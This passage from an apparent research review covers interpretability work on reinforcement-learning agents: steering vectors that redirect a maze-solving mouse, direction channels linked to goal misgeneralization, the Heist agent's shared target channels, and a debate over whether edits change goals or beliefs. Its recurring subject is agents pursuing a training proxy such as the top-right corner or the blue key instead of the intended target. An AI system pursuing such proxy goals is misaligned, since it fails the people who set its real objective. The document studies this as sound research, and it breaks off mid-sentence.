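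A vector from a small maze can fail in a much larger one. When Turner added the vector from seed 1 in seed 60, the mouse navigated competently to the middle of the maze instead of the top-right corner.

This is what one would expect if the vector marks a place in the image. Small mazes sit in the middle of the grid, so the top right of seed 1 is near the centre of seed 60, assuming that the corridor added to seed 1 was short or that the part near the maze matters most. The vector from seed 1 had no effect in its own maze, but its effect in seed 60 shows that it can influence the agent.

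Turner was puzzled that the vector transfers at all, because he expected information about going to the top right to be entangled with information about the walls. The limited reach of the convolutions partly explains the transfer, because the two source mazes produce identical activations far from the corridor, so the vector can't carry any information about the walls there. Near the corridor, the vector probably does depend on the surrounding walls, which could be why it transfers imperfectly to seed 28.

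Only these three transfers are on record, and nobody has reported a success rate across random pairs of mazes. Mini and colleagues say that the vector "often transfers", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

### Combining it with the cheese vector

If $v$ is the cheese vector, the experimenter can subtract it and add the top-right vector in the same forward pass:

$$h' = h - v + t.$$

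When both vectors are applied, the mouse ignores the cheese and goes all the way to the top-right corner. Turner called this stunning, and Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two vectors did not interfere destructively.

The paper demonstrates the combination of vectors on selected mazes. According to the main text, the combination achieves both effects, but according to the appendix heading, the vectors only "sometimes" do not interfere. The weaker claim is safer because there is no count of the mazes in which the combination worked.

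It is also less surprising when the cheese is far from the corridor, at least, because the two vectors then change different activations and can't interfere at the edited layer. On the starting square, applying both vectors gives exactly the activations the network would compute for a maze with the corridor open and no cheese, and a mouse in that maze should go to the top right.

The test is an easy one in another respect, because both edits push the agent the same way at a decision square. Stronger evidence would come from edits that pull in different directions, such as adding the top-right vector while clamping a cell of channel 55 in the bottom right. A commenter on Turner's post suggested a way to make the claim precise. Let $f$ be the next few layers and define

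$$D(a,b)=f(h+av+bt)-f(h).$$

The effects are additive if $D(a,b)=D(a,0)+D(0,b)$. The published examples use only $a=-1$ and $b=1$, and it would be useful to know how far from those values the equation roughly holds.

### Why each vector works in only one direction

Subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect in seeds 0 and 2 either. Turner wrote, "I wish I knew why." By contrast, subtracting the cheese vector works, but adding it does nothing.

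Some of the asymmetry comes from the mazes in which the team made the edits. In a maze with cheese, subtracting the cheese vector produces the activations for the same maze without cheese. In a maze without the corridor, adding the top-right vector produces the activations for a maze that has it. Both of these edits work, and both lead to activations that a real picture could produce. The reverse edits correspond to something like doubled cheese or less than no corridor, which the network never saw in training.

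Subtracting the vector should therefore work in a maze where the corridor is already open. It is guaranteed to work on the starting square, because $A(m',c,s)-t$ equals $A(m,c,s)$, the activations with the corridor closed, and closing the corridor weakens the agent's tendency to go to the top right. The claim that "you can't subtract the top-right vector" is true of the mazes the team used, but not of mazes in general.

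This doesn't explain why the reverse edits do so little, rather than having the opposite effect or disrupting the policy. A commenter on Turner's post proposed that the vector represents a path, so adding it creates the illusion of a path, but subtracting it changes nothing when there is no path to remove. Another commenter replied that the network presumably uses the path to compute some kind of attraction to the top right, and that subtracting the attraction should have an effect whether or not there is a path. On this view, if the edited layer is closer to representing the path than the attraction, a similar vector from a later layer, where the network may already have computed the attraction, might work in both directions. That experiment may be difficult, since Turner recalled that the cheese vector only gave good results at this layer.

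The ReLUs could also be responsible, because they discard negative values. One commenter pointed out that the failure of subtraction and the breakdown at large coefficients are both nonlinear responses of the later layers, and that they seem like separate puzzles only because zero looks like a special coefficient. Plotting the next few layers' response against the coefficient would show where the response flattens out and whether anything unusual happens at zero.

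Mini and colleagues hypothesize instead that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the top right and that the vector raises it. This fits the results of adding the vector but is harder to reconcile with the results of subtracting it. The unedited agent already goes towards the corner in many mazes, so its priority can't be at the minimum, and subtracting the vector should lower it.

### A command or a corridor

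The two mazes that produce the vector have different walls, but the mouse has the same history and the same cheese in both. The simplest description of the difference is that one maze has an open path to the extreme top right, though Turner introduced the edit as a "motivational vector".

A commenter on Turner's post showed how this could change the agent's behavior without changing what it values. Suppose the agent values being at position $(x,y)$ according to

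$$u = x + y + 10\cdot[\text{found cheese}].$$

A 13 by 13 maze in the middle of the grid has its top-right corner at (18, 18), counting from zero, which is worth 18 + 18 = 36. Cheese at (14, 14) is worth 14 + 14 + 10 = 38, so the agent goes to the cheese. If it perceives a path to (24, 24), which is worth 48, it goes to the top right instead. Subtracting the vector changes nothing, since the best reachable corner is still worth 36. The commenter thought this formula was probably very over-simplified, and it ignores distance, which mattered in the regressions. But unlike the priority hypothesis, it explains why adding the vector has an effect and subtracting it does not.

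Turner's experience making the vector also suggests that the network detects more than open space in the corner. The corner had to be reachable, and opening an isolated square in the extreme top right didn't work. A network that detected only open space might have responded to that square. However, a single square changes far fewer pixels than a corridor does, so the signal may have been too weak.

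The transfer to seed 2 is harder to explain with a literal corridor, because a corridor copied from seed 0 may not connect to the passages of seed 2. The network may respond to a less specific pattern, such as a stretch of open squares near the top right, whether or not a route leads there. The agent would still navigate the maze, because the activations for the rest of the walls are intact.

The vector might also just make the mouse go up and right, as it seemed to in seed 28. Trim and Grayston found some evidence that the unedited network doesn't work this way. With the cheese removed, the mouse moved up with a probability of over 80%, which could have been just a preference for going up. They then let it choose between going up and going left, where left was a step closer to its goal, and it went left with a probability of 96%. In that maze, at least, the unedited network was following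 a route to a place, but the edited network might behave differently.

Overall, the results fit better with the vector representing an open path toward the top-right corner than with it acting as a command to go there. Shifting the vector by a few cells before adding it would test this directly, and would be easy because the layer keeps the spatial layout of the image. The mouse should head for the shifted location if the vector marks a place, but still go to the real corner if the vector is a command. Adding seed 1's vector in seed 60 was a rough version of this test, and the mouse went to the middle of the maze.

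## Direction channels near the output and the pull of the corner

The cheese-tracking channels and the top-right vector are both halfway through the network, where the activations still describe places in the maze. The later layers turn those places into a move. In July 2023, a participant in ARENA, a training programme in AI alignment, studied the last convolutional layer of the same network to find out why the mouse sometimes chooses the corner. The resulting paper, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, used the 2023 team's software but did not build on their edits.

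Only two fully connected layers come after this layer. Each of its channels is an 8 by 8 grid, and a ReLU has already set the negative values to zero. Channels are numbered separately in each layer, so channel 7 here is unrelated to the cheese-tracking channel 7 in the middle of the network.

### Two mazes that differ by one wall

The post uses two mazes that are identical except for a single wall. The mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one maze and right in the other. A channel with the same activations in both mazes can't carry the information that distinguishes these moves, but a channel whose activations change a lot might. Because some activations vary more than others anyway, the post suggests comparing each change with that activation's standard deviation over random mazes.

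Channel 121 had the strongest effect. The author rotated both mazes into all four orientations and added up the channel's 64 values for each of the eight resulting pictures. The totals were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two pictures where the route to the cheese starts upward, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

Adding up the grid's values ignores where the high ones are, but the author had looked and found only that they occur around the mouse. In the middle of the network, channel 55 has its high values at the cheese. Somewhere between the two layers, the network combines the positions of the cheese, mouse and walls into a signal for the mouse's square.

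### Up to the cheese or up to the corner

The eight pictures don't show whether channel 121 means "the cheese is up" or just "go up". At a decision square, one can be true without the other. The post compares two sets of 1,000 mazes, each 25 by 25, in which the mouse was at the decision square and the channel's total was above 30. The cheese was in the historical goal region in one set and elsewhere in the other. The post makes the same comparison for channel 73, which has a high total when the mouse should go right.

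The table shows the percentage of mazes in each category. "Follows" means that the mouse's most likely move is in the channel's direction.

| What lies in the channel's direction | Mouse's move | 121 (up), cheese in region | 121 (up), cheese elsewhere | 73 (right), cheese in region | 73 (right), cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Follows | 99.5 | 34.7 | 98 | 33 |
| Cheese | Doesn't follow | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
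| Corner | Follows | 0.2 | 60.4 | 0 | 65 |
| Corner | Doesn't follow | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

When the cheese was in the region where training placed it, a high total in channel 121 almost always meant that the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the corner was up in 61% of mazes with a high total. The mouse still went up in 95% of these mazes, so it usually turned away from the cheese. Moving the cheese hardly changed how well the channel predicted the mouse's move, but the channel no longer reliably predicted the direction of the cheese.

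Channel 121 doesn't determine the move alone. With the cheese outside the training region, the mouse went up in 99% of the mazes where the corner was up, but in only 89% of those where the cheese was up. In the remaining 11%, other parts of the network presumably pushed the mouse toward the corner strongly enough to outweigh the channel.

The figures for channel 73 were so similar that the author checked three times for a mistake. Up and right are symmetrical in this task, but trained networks often don't reproduce such symmetries. The similarity is relevant to Turner's guess that the agent is much easier to send to the top left than to the bottom right. If the network has a stronger tendency to go up, it doesn't appear in how the mouse responds once either channel is high. It could still appear in how often each channel is high, but the tables can't show this because they include only mazes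 with a total above 30.

The contrast between the training region and the rest of the maze is probably exaggerated. When the cheese is in the training region, the decision square is on average closer to both the cheese and the corner, and the author didn't control for this. A channel that is only more accurate at short range would produce some of the same difference. The post also plots channel 121's accuracy against the cheese's distance from the corner. The channel indicates the way to the cheese less often as that distance grows, which is consistent with the effect on behaviour that Mini and colleagues measured.

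### Zeroing channel 121

The mouse might have gone up in those mazes even without channel 121. To test this, the author zeroed the whole channel throughout each run in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The route to that corner seldom requires going up, so a channel that makes the mouse go up should mostly hinder it there. The mazes were 15 by 15 because the agent almost never reaches cheese in that corner of a 25 by 25 maze.

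| | Original agent found the cheese | Original agent didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited agent found the cheese** | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| **Edited agent didn't** | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The success rate rose from 40% to 52%. (The four figures add up to 98%. The missing two percentage points are unexplained in the post, but are too few to change the result.) The table is more informative than the success rates because it compares the agents maze by maze. The edit turned failure into success in 157 mazes and success into failure in 35. If the agent's random moves alone caused these changes, the two numbers should be about equal.

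This is good evidence that channel 121 helps make the mouse go up, but weaker evidence that the corner is a goal. Any agent with a reduced tendency to go up should find cheese in the bottom right more often and cheese in the top left less often. The experiment didn't include mazes with cheese in the top left, where the author's reading of the channel predicts that zeroing it would do harm. It also didn't compare zeroing channel 121 with zeroing another channel.

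In 42% of the mazes, neither version of the agent reached the cheese. Channel 121 is therefore only part of what keeps the agent from the bottom right. The post lists other channels that seem to correspond to a direction, including a second one for "up" (channel 71) and one for "up or right" (channel 7), either of which could have the same effect.

### Adding up the pushes

The author's hypothesis is that the network contains many components like channel 121. Each responds to different features of the maze and, when active, pushes for a particular move. The final layers add up the pushes. If $p_i(a)$ is component $i$'s push for move $a$, the mouse goes to the cheese when

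$$\sum_i p_i(a_{\text{cheese}})>\sum_i p_i(a_{\text{corner}}),$$

where $a_{\text{cheese}}$ and $a_{\text{corner}}$ are the moves at the decision square that lead to each place. Goal misgeneralization then happens when too many components become active for the move towards the corner.

The adding up is less surprising, since a fully connected layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. The claim that single channels have consistent directions is more substantial, but it has been checked on random mazes only for channels 121 and 73. The directions of the other eight channels on the list were read from the eight rotated pictures.

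A commenter pointed out that this is close to shard theory. The author agreed but hadn't had the theory in mind while writing. The match is looser than it seems, because a cheese shard would push the agent towards the cheese wherever the cheese was, whereas channel 121 pushes the agent up, which leads towards the cheese in one maze and the corner in another. If the network has separate influences for its two targets, they must act before this layer and feed into the same direction channels.

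For the same reason, the post's suggestion that goal misgeneralization may be "localizable to specific channels" needs some care. Channel 121 has much the same effect in both sets of mazes, making the mouse go up. The reason for going up differs, and it comes from earlier layers. The author accepts that the hypothesis doesn't explain why the components become active on the way to the corner, but offers a "wild guess" that the mouse first learned to go to the top right, as a rough substitute for finding the cheese, and then gradually learned to go to the cheese itself. On this account, training stopped once the mouse succeeded every time, with the older goal still partly in place. Brown and Young later found that agents trained on two goals in succession kept valuing features of the earlier one, which makes the guess more plausible. Copies of this network saved at different points in training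 would show whether it learned to go to the corner first.

The author also zeroed the sixteen channels that seemed most important in the original pair of mazes, all at the same time. Many of the arrows changed, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The author concludes that the information is spread over many channels. That is likely, but this experiment adds little support for it. Some of the sixteen presumably push for the right move and some against it, so removing both kinds can leave the balance unchanged. Zero is also an unnatural value for some channels, such as channel 7, whose total ranges from about 20 to 55. Copying the sixteen channels from one maze of the pair into the other would avoid both problems, because every channel would carry a realistic signal for the opposite move.

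The regular layout of the mazes may partly explain why the directions are so easy to read. With coordinates counted from zero, squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always wall, so only about half of the squares vary. Every junction is on an even-even square, and from any other open square the mouse can move only vertically or only horizontally. The author wonders whether a network trained on less regular mazes would have a clear "go up" channel at all.

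### Direction channels in a Sokoban agent

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes similar channels in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's network is recurrent, so unlike the maze agent it can keep a plan from one step to the next. Many of its channels each represent one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box or the player will later move in that direction from there. Other channels mark the next move at the player's square, much as channel 121 has high values around the mouse. Four more, one per direction, copy that move to every square for the final layers to use.

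Taufeeque and colleagues tested the channels more directly than the maze study did. They edited the channels on 10,000 moves and counted how often the agent made the different move they had chosen. It did so 99.7% of the time when they edited the four channels nearest the output, and 88.1% of the time when they edited the channels for future movements. Testing channels 121 and 73 this way would be more informative than measuring how often the mouse finds the cheese, which depends on many moves in a row.

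In the Sokoban network, channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square until one dominates, before the final layers combine them. When the researchers removed the connections between the channels for pushing a box down and right, two equally good routes both stayed active. Something similar could happen in the maze agent before its last convolutional layer, which would explain why the mouse so rarely goes against a high total in channel 121 or 73. If so, the two channels should seldom be high at the same time. If the final layers mostly determine the direction instead, both channels should often be high at decision squares where one target is up and the other is to the right.

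### Where the mouse's distance from the cheese starts to matter

In 2024, a researcher studying the same network looked for the layers where the cheese's effect depends on how close the mouse is to it. The mazes were 15 by 15 and had no inner walls. Without cheese, the arrows pointed clearly to the top right only near the other edges and corners, and they had no consistent direction in the middle. Adding cheese changed the arrows around it but had little effect farther away.

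For each layer $\ell$, the study compared the activations $A_\ell$ with and without cheese while the mouse was at square $x$:

$$D_\ell(x)=\frac{\lVert A_\ell(\text{cheese},x)-A_\ell(\text{no cheese},x)\rVert}{\sqrt{n_\ell}},$$

where $n_\ell$ is the number of activations in the layer. The cheese stayed in the bottom-left corner while the mouse moved diagonally away from it, from the adjacent square (1, 1) to the opposite corner at (14, 14). In the first two blocks, the difference barely depended on where the mouse was. It began to do so at the first residual addition of the third block, and did so most in the fully connected layer that follows the convolutions. There it peaked with the mouse next to the cheese and had mostly faded once the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal.

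Comparing layers with this measure is risky. It doesn't adjust for the usual size of a layer's activations, so layers with larger values will tend to show larger differences. It also averages over the entire layer, so a strong change in only a few cells of a large grid looks small. This favours the later layers, which have smaller grids. The measure is more trustworthy for showing how the difference falls with distance within a single layer.

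The study also trained probes to detect whether the maze contained cheese. They were almost perfectly accurate at most layers and about 90% accurate at the policy head. In the first block they needed dozens of activations or more, but at the layer where the 2023 team made its edits, one was enough. The single-activation result probably depends on the size of the maze. An activation in the middle of that layer responds to an area only slightly wider than 15 squares, so no single activation could detect cheese everywhere in a 25 by 25 maze.

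Other probes estimated the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese. At the edited layer, a probe with 10,000 activations accounted for 98% of the variation in distance. At the first residual addition of the third block, far fewer activations gave good estimates. The second result is better evidence that the network itself computes something like distance, because a probe with 10,000 weights can compute the distance from separate information about the two positions, and an empty 15 by 15 maze allows only 50,400 arrangements of mouse and cheese.

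These are correlations, as the researcher acknowledges, and a room without walls is unlike anything in the agent's training. The short range of the cheese's influence probably doesn't carry over to ordinary mazes, where the agent usually reaches the cheese even when it lies outside the training region. The finding about the layer at which distance starts to matter is more plausible because it fits the other findings. The edited layer marks where the cheese is, and the last convolutional layer indicates which way to go from the mouse's square, so the third block has to combine the two. Editing the distance signal there without changing the cheese's position would show whether the agent uses that signal to choose between the cheese and the corner.

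## A second agent that must choose among keys and a gem

The maze contains only one object, so studying the cheese agent can't reveal how a network distinguishes several objects and chooses one. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, examines this in Heist, another Procgen game. Paul Colognese and Narmeen Oozeer, a co-author of the bilinear study, collaborated on an early version of the work.

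In Heist, the agent moves through a maze to reach a gem. Up to three locks block the way, and each opens only with the key of the same colour. In levels with all three locks, the agent always has to collect the blue key first, then the green, then the red. The simplest levels have no keys or locks. Only the gem earns a reward, so during training a key is useful only for opening its lock.

The author used the smaller network from the CoinRun study, which has five convolutional layers instead of the maze agent's fifteen, so that there would be fewer layers to analyse. Training used an unlimited supply of levels and took about 800 million steps, four times as many as for the maze agent. By the end, the agent earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. The small network didn't learn the game when trained on a fixed set of a few hundred levels, which is enough for the full-size network.

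Efficiency has little effect on which target the agent chooses. In a maze without locks, where it could go straight to any of the four objects, it took the blue key first about 93% of the time, even though going to the gem would have earned the reward at once. In training, going to the blue key first had been right whenever there was one, so nothing had discouraged the habit. The maze agent's attraction to the top-right corner has a similar origin.

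### The same channels for every object

To see how the network distinguishes the objects, the author built a T-shaped maze with the agent at the base and an object at the end of one arm. The agent walked through the maze once. At each step, the author ran the network on four versions of the picture, identical except that the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. Each channel has four curves, one per object, showing its average activation at each step.

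The author found channels that responded to all four objects at different levels, rather than a separate channel for each object. The response curves for the different objects rose and fell together, with gaps between them. Their correlation averaged 0.956 in a layer called conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer.

The gaps are better evidence for shared channels than the correlations are. Suppose that a channel's average activation at step $t$, with object $e$ in the maze, is

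$$x_e(t)=b(t)+c_e,$$

where $b(t)$ depends on the maze and the agent's position, and $c_e$ on the object. The correlation between any two curves is then exactly 1, because correlation ignores constants. It is also 1 if $c_e$ is the same for every object, which means that the channel can't tell them apart at all. All four curves come from the same walk, so even channels that have nothing to do with keys should be highly correlated. The gaps don't have this problem, although the author plotted them only for the channels that differed most between objects.

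Averaging over a whole channel also discards where the activity is. The blue key could have a higher average than the green key because the same cells respond more strongly or because more cells respond. Only the first explanation fits the claim that activation strength identifies the target.

The author contrasts these shared channels with the dedicated cheese channels in the maze network, and suggests that agents with one goal and agents with several may represent their goals differently. That may be true, but a channel that follows the only object in the game will look dedicated to that object even if it would respond just as strongly to a key. Drawing a key in the maze network's input and checking whether channel 55 responds would test this. The two networks also differ in depth and in how many levels they trained on, and either difference could affect how they represent objects.

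The Heist network has separate detectors for the keys and the gem in its first convolutional layer. Five channels each detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, another five detect the red key, and three detect the gem. The objects share channels in later layers.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activation identifies the target, changing the level should change the target. The author tested this in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm and the positions varying between trials. The edit adds the same number $c$ to every activation in a layer:

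$$h'_{k,i,j}=h_{k,i,j}+c \quad\text{for every channel } k \text{ and cell } (i,j).$$

This edit uses a single number, so it is much cruder than the cheese vector, which has a separate value for each of 32,768 activations. A single number contains no information about where any object is. If the agent still walks to the green key after the edit, it must be finding the key from the differences between activations, which the edit does not change at that layer.

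The author tried a range of offsets in each layer. These are the most notable results:

| Layer | Offset | First object collected |
|---|---|---|
| None edited | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value found | Gem, 50% |

The switch from blue to green is almost complete, and the agent still navigates well. At extreme offsets, it more often collects nothing. The percentages are the highest found in a search over many offsets, so they probably overstate the effect somewhat, but not by enough to explain the change from blue to green.

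The author suggests that the red key is harder to select because it always comes last among the keys, so the network has learned most strongly not to pursue it first. The gem comes later still, and no offset in conv4a got the agent to take it first more than 3% of the time. An offset in conv1a, an earlier layer, raised this to 50%. The author thinks an edit this early bypasses the learned order because it acts before the network has combined its information about the objects.

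A simpler possibility is that a large enough offset might swamp the blue-key and red-key detectors in the first layer. An agent that couldn't see any keys would presumably go to the gem, as it does in levels without keys. Running the unedited network with the three keys erased from the picture would show how often the agent goes to the gem, and whether its route looks the same as it does with the offset.

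An offset also gives less control than one would expect from the best figures, because it is hard to predict which value will select which object. The red key, for example, needs a negative offset in conv4a and a positive one in conv2a, so an experimenter has to search for the right value in each layer. In the maze network, by contrast, an experimenter can roughly predict where the mouse will go from the position of the edited cell in channel 55.

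### Vectors for keys

The author also tried steering vectors made like the cheese vector, to draw the agent towards an object or away from it, and found them far less effective than the offset. This is surprising for the vectors meant to remove an object, because subtracting the blue-key vector on the starting square gives exactly the activations for the same maze without the blue key, as with cheese. An agent that otherwise takes the blue key first should then choose something else, at least for its first move.

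The changing positions of the objects might explain the failure. A vector computed with the blue key in the left arm would hide a key there but have little effect on one in the right arm. The cheese vector likewise transfers only to mazes with cheese at or near the same place in the picture. If position is the reason, computing a new vector for each arrangement should make subtraction work much better.

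Wei's student project, *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had proposed a key vector in a different game in October 2023. The conjecture, which comes from Turner and colleagues, is that adding vectors of this kind can deeply change a model's properties without retraining. Wei trained agents on two small grid worlds from the Minigrid collection. In one of the grid worlds, DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal.

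Wei computes the key vector in the same way as the cheese vector and expects that subtracting it will make the agent avoid the key. According to the slides, the effect persists once the agent has moved and the cancellation is no longer exact. However, the slides give no success rate and list replicating the maze results in the new environment as future work, so the project is weak evidence that the method works there.

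Minigrid would be a hard test for a fixed vector. Its agents normally see only a small area in front of them, so the key's position in the image changes whenever the agent turns or takes a step. Wei lists this limited vision among the differences from the maze task. In the maze task, one vector can keep cancelling the cheese's effect because the cheese stays in the same place throughout a run.

Researchers had similar trouble with another agent that has many goals. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a survival and crafting game. The researchers used linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. They hoped the directions the probes learned would work as steering vectors for different goals, but they had little success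 redirecting the agent with them. A direction can predict what an agent will do next even if the agent doesn't use that direction to decide.

### Regions still to be visited

To find out why an offset changes the target, the author tracked each channel's average activation through whole episodes. In the channels that varied most, the average jumped each time the agent collected an object. In channel 18 of conv4a, it rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end.

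The individual cells show where this change comes from. Strongly negative values follow the layout of the maze and cover the areas the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around that object rise from strongly negative to nearly zero. The author calls this spatial gating.

On this account, a positive offset works because it makes the activations early in the game resemble those from a later stage. The activations are strongly negative at the start, before any object is collected. Raising them all brings the layer closer to its state after the blue key is gone, so the agent goes for the green key. The best offset for the green key is 4.8, which is plausible because channel 18 rises by 11.8 over the episode, or about 3.9 for each of three keys. However, channel 18 is one of the channels that change most, so 4.8 is probably much more than many other channels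 ever change in normal play.

The red key fits this account less well. If raising the activations moves the agent along the sequence from blue to green, raising them further should eventually move it on to red. In conv4a, the red key instead needed an offset in the opposite direction, which should resemble an even earlier stage of the game. The author is unsure why, and suggests that the signal may wrap around. The results for conv2a fit better, since the offset that favours the gem is higher than the one that favours the red key, as expected if the gem comes later. The two offsets differ by only 0.1, though, and the agent took the gem in just 12% of trials.

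The author also describes the negative values in two incompatible ways, as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing future objectives until their turn comes. Setting the negative values in a region to zero should make the agent less interested in that region under the first description and more interested under the second.

### Setting a region to zero

The author ran this test in the cross-shaped maze by clamping the activations to zero in the regions covering three of the four arms. The walls were unchanged, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but in every trial it went to the arm whose activations were not clamped. In the published example, the unedited agent goes to the blue key and the edited agent goes to the green one. These results support the idea that the negative values mark places worth visiting, and are evidence against the idea that they suppress future objectives.

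The author also moved the objects to different arms. The agent avoided a clamped region whichever object was there, so the edit acts on the place rather than the object. To find the channels responsible, the author started with all 32 in the layer and removed them from the edit one at a time as long as it still worked. Thirteen channels were enough to repel the agent from a region every time. Leaving out one of the thirteen could lower the success rate by up to 25%, depending on the channel.

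This is the strongest causal evidence in the thesis, as the author also argues. Zero is within the normal range of these activations and close to the value the network produces around an object the agent has already collected. The edit therefore resembles a situation that arises in normal operation, whereas an offset of 4.8 across a whole layer may not.

But clamping a region erases everything those channels contain about it, including positive values and any sign of the object. An agent that couldn't detect an object in an arm would have no reason to go there, whichever object it was. The 100% result is therefore equally compatible with a separate signal for "still to be visited" and with the network no longer detecting the objects. To tell these apart, an experimenter could clamp the corridor leading to an object but not the cells around it, or set only the negative values to zero.

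The gating account also requires that negative values reach later layers of the Heist network. A ReLU directly after the layer would turn both −12 and −1 into zero, so the rest of the network couldn't distinguish a region still to be visited from one the agent had finished with. In the maze network, residual connections carry negative values past the ReLU. Without some such route in the Heist network, clamping could affect the agent only by removing positive values, and the negative regions would be a by-product of the computation.

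### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The author trained linear probes on each layer to identify the current target and the direction to move in. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Layer | Direction | Current target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25.1 | 20.0 |
| conv2a | 42.7 | 96.6 |
| conv3a | 63.6 | 99.3 |
| conv4a | 51.7 | 97.6 |
| First fully connected | 62.9 | 87.5 |
| Second fully connected | 67.3 | 76.8 |
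| Third fully connected | 21.1 | 20.4 |

The author reads this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers work out how to reach it. The rise and fall in target accuracy fits that reading, as does the maze network, where places come before directions. Direction accuracy fits less well, because it is already 63.6% in conv3a, falls in the next layer, and peaks only 3.7 percentage points above its conv3a level.

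The scores for the first and last layers look odd. In the first layer, single channels detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, and the blue key is the current target whenever it is visible. A probe on the whole layer could have used those channels, so its 20% score probably reflects a problem in training the probe. The author attributes the collapse in the last layer to the network compressing its information into action probabilities and a value estimate. But the action probabilities determine where the agent moves, so a probe with access to them should predict direction well. Perhaps the probed layer produces only the value estimate, or the direction to be predicted isn't always the agent's own move.

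The network might also represent each object separately despite the shared channels. Networks often pack several unrelated features into one channel, which researchers call polysemanticity, and a channel that responds to four objects could be an example. To separate such features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, called latents, with only a few active at a time. If the Heist network represented each object separately, the autoencoder should have found a latent for each.

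The author trained five autoencoders for each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many latents as channels. The latents again responded to several objects at different levels. Clamping one latent at a single location in a maze with four arms sent the agent to different objects depending on the value, much as clamping one of the original channels had. The author concludes that the network really does represent its targets in this shared way.

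This conclusion depends on how sparse the autoencoders were. They explained nearly 100% of the variance, and the agent played about as well as usual when their output replaced the original activations. An autoencoder with so many latents could do this by copying each channel, using one latent for positive values and another for negative ones. It would then reproduce the shared channels whether or not a better decomposition existed. The average number of active latents per position would indicate how likely this is.

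Most of the successful edits to single locations used values far outside the normal range, so the author treats them as evidence about what the weights can respond to rather than how the agent ordinarily picks a target. The author has the same reservation about the offsets, which may imitate a later stage of the game, as in the gating account, or may redirect the agent through a mechanism that the network never uses on its own.

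Most of these results come from one of 60 copies of the network saved at different points in training. The author found the negative regions in other copies too, but the details of individual channels changed over training, so channel 18 and the set of thirteen may have no special role in earlier or later copies. A full-size network might also solve Heist differently, and the author names replication in other games and architectures as the most important next step.

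## Whether the edits change a goal or a belief about location

When Mini and colleagues announced their results in March 2023, they wrote that they had "algebraically modified the net's runtime goals." They treated channel 55, whose positive activations follow the cheese, as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter questioned this, arguing that moving the cheese should most directly change the agent's model of where the cheese is. The commenter thought it at least as likely that channel 55 simply encodes the agent's belief about the cheese's location.

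The same question can arise about a person. Someone who hears, wrongly, that their favourite café has moved to another street will walk to that street, still wanting the same coffee. Someone else might walk there because they would now rather go to the library on that street. They take the same route, so watching them walk doesn't show which of them has a new goal.

For the mouse, let $\hat c$ be the place where the agent takes the cheese to be, and let $g$ be the rule that turns this into a destination. When the agent is going for the cheese, $g(\hat c)=\hat c$. An edit that sends the mouse to some other place $x$ could work in either of two ways:

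$$\hat c \to x \ \text{ with } g \text{ unchanged}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad g(\cdot)\to x \ \text{ with } \hat c \text{ unchanged}.$$

The mouse ends up at $x$ in both cases, so its arrival there is no evidence for one over the other.

### The replies from Grietzer and Turner

Peli Grietzer answered that several channels encode the cheese's location, and that each seems to start a computation that encourages the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. He suggested thinking of each as a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations. If he is right, channel 55 is an input to one particular cheese-seeking computation rather than a general record of the cheese's position that the whole network uses. That makes it more natural to call the channel part of a motivation. But the objection remains, because the channel could still affect that computation only by indicating a location.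 The evidence that the conditions differ was also thin. His examples were channels 42 and 88, and editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55.

Turner's reply was mostly about what "motivation" means. He uses "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a target area of the maze. The target follows the cheese whenever there is cheese. The agent's belief about the cheese's location is one component of that computation, so changing the belief changes part of the motivation. He added that motivation must eventually reduce to operations that aren't themselves motivational. He expected this to feel strange at first, and to make people ask where the motivation really is if a channel is "just noting where the cheese is". Possibly more than anything else, he wished he could get people to learn to break talk of goals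 down into mechanical parts and build it up again from them.

Turner is surely right that nobody will find a single activation that constitutes wanting, but his definition is too broad to answer the commenter's question, which was whether the edit changes what the agent seeks or where it believes that thing is. The March announcement is true under his definition in either case. The computation that attracts the mouse to cheese presumably starts with filters that detect yellow pixels. Disabling those filters would also count as changing the motivation, though most people would say that it blinded the agent.

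There is a theoretical argument against separating an agent's goal from its belief about location. Reinforcement learning normally treats the description of the world's state and the reward function that evaluates it as distinct components. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that both emerge together from the agent's goal, which determines which differences between experiences matter to the agent. The maze network fits this account in one respect, since it probably has eleven channels for cheese only because reaching cheese earned the reward. But even if a goal and a belief have a common origin, they can later become separate, and an edit might change one without the other.

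### Control over an agent that makes plans

The commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simpler operations and that changing the believed location redirects the mouse, but objected that editing beliefs won't give "scalable" control. In the commenter's view, if an agent is smart enough and its plans are complicated enough, the state of its world model won't map reliably to the kind of thing it does, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket or petting all the cats in the environment.

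A simple model of a planner makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose the agent chooses the plan

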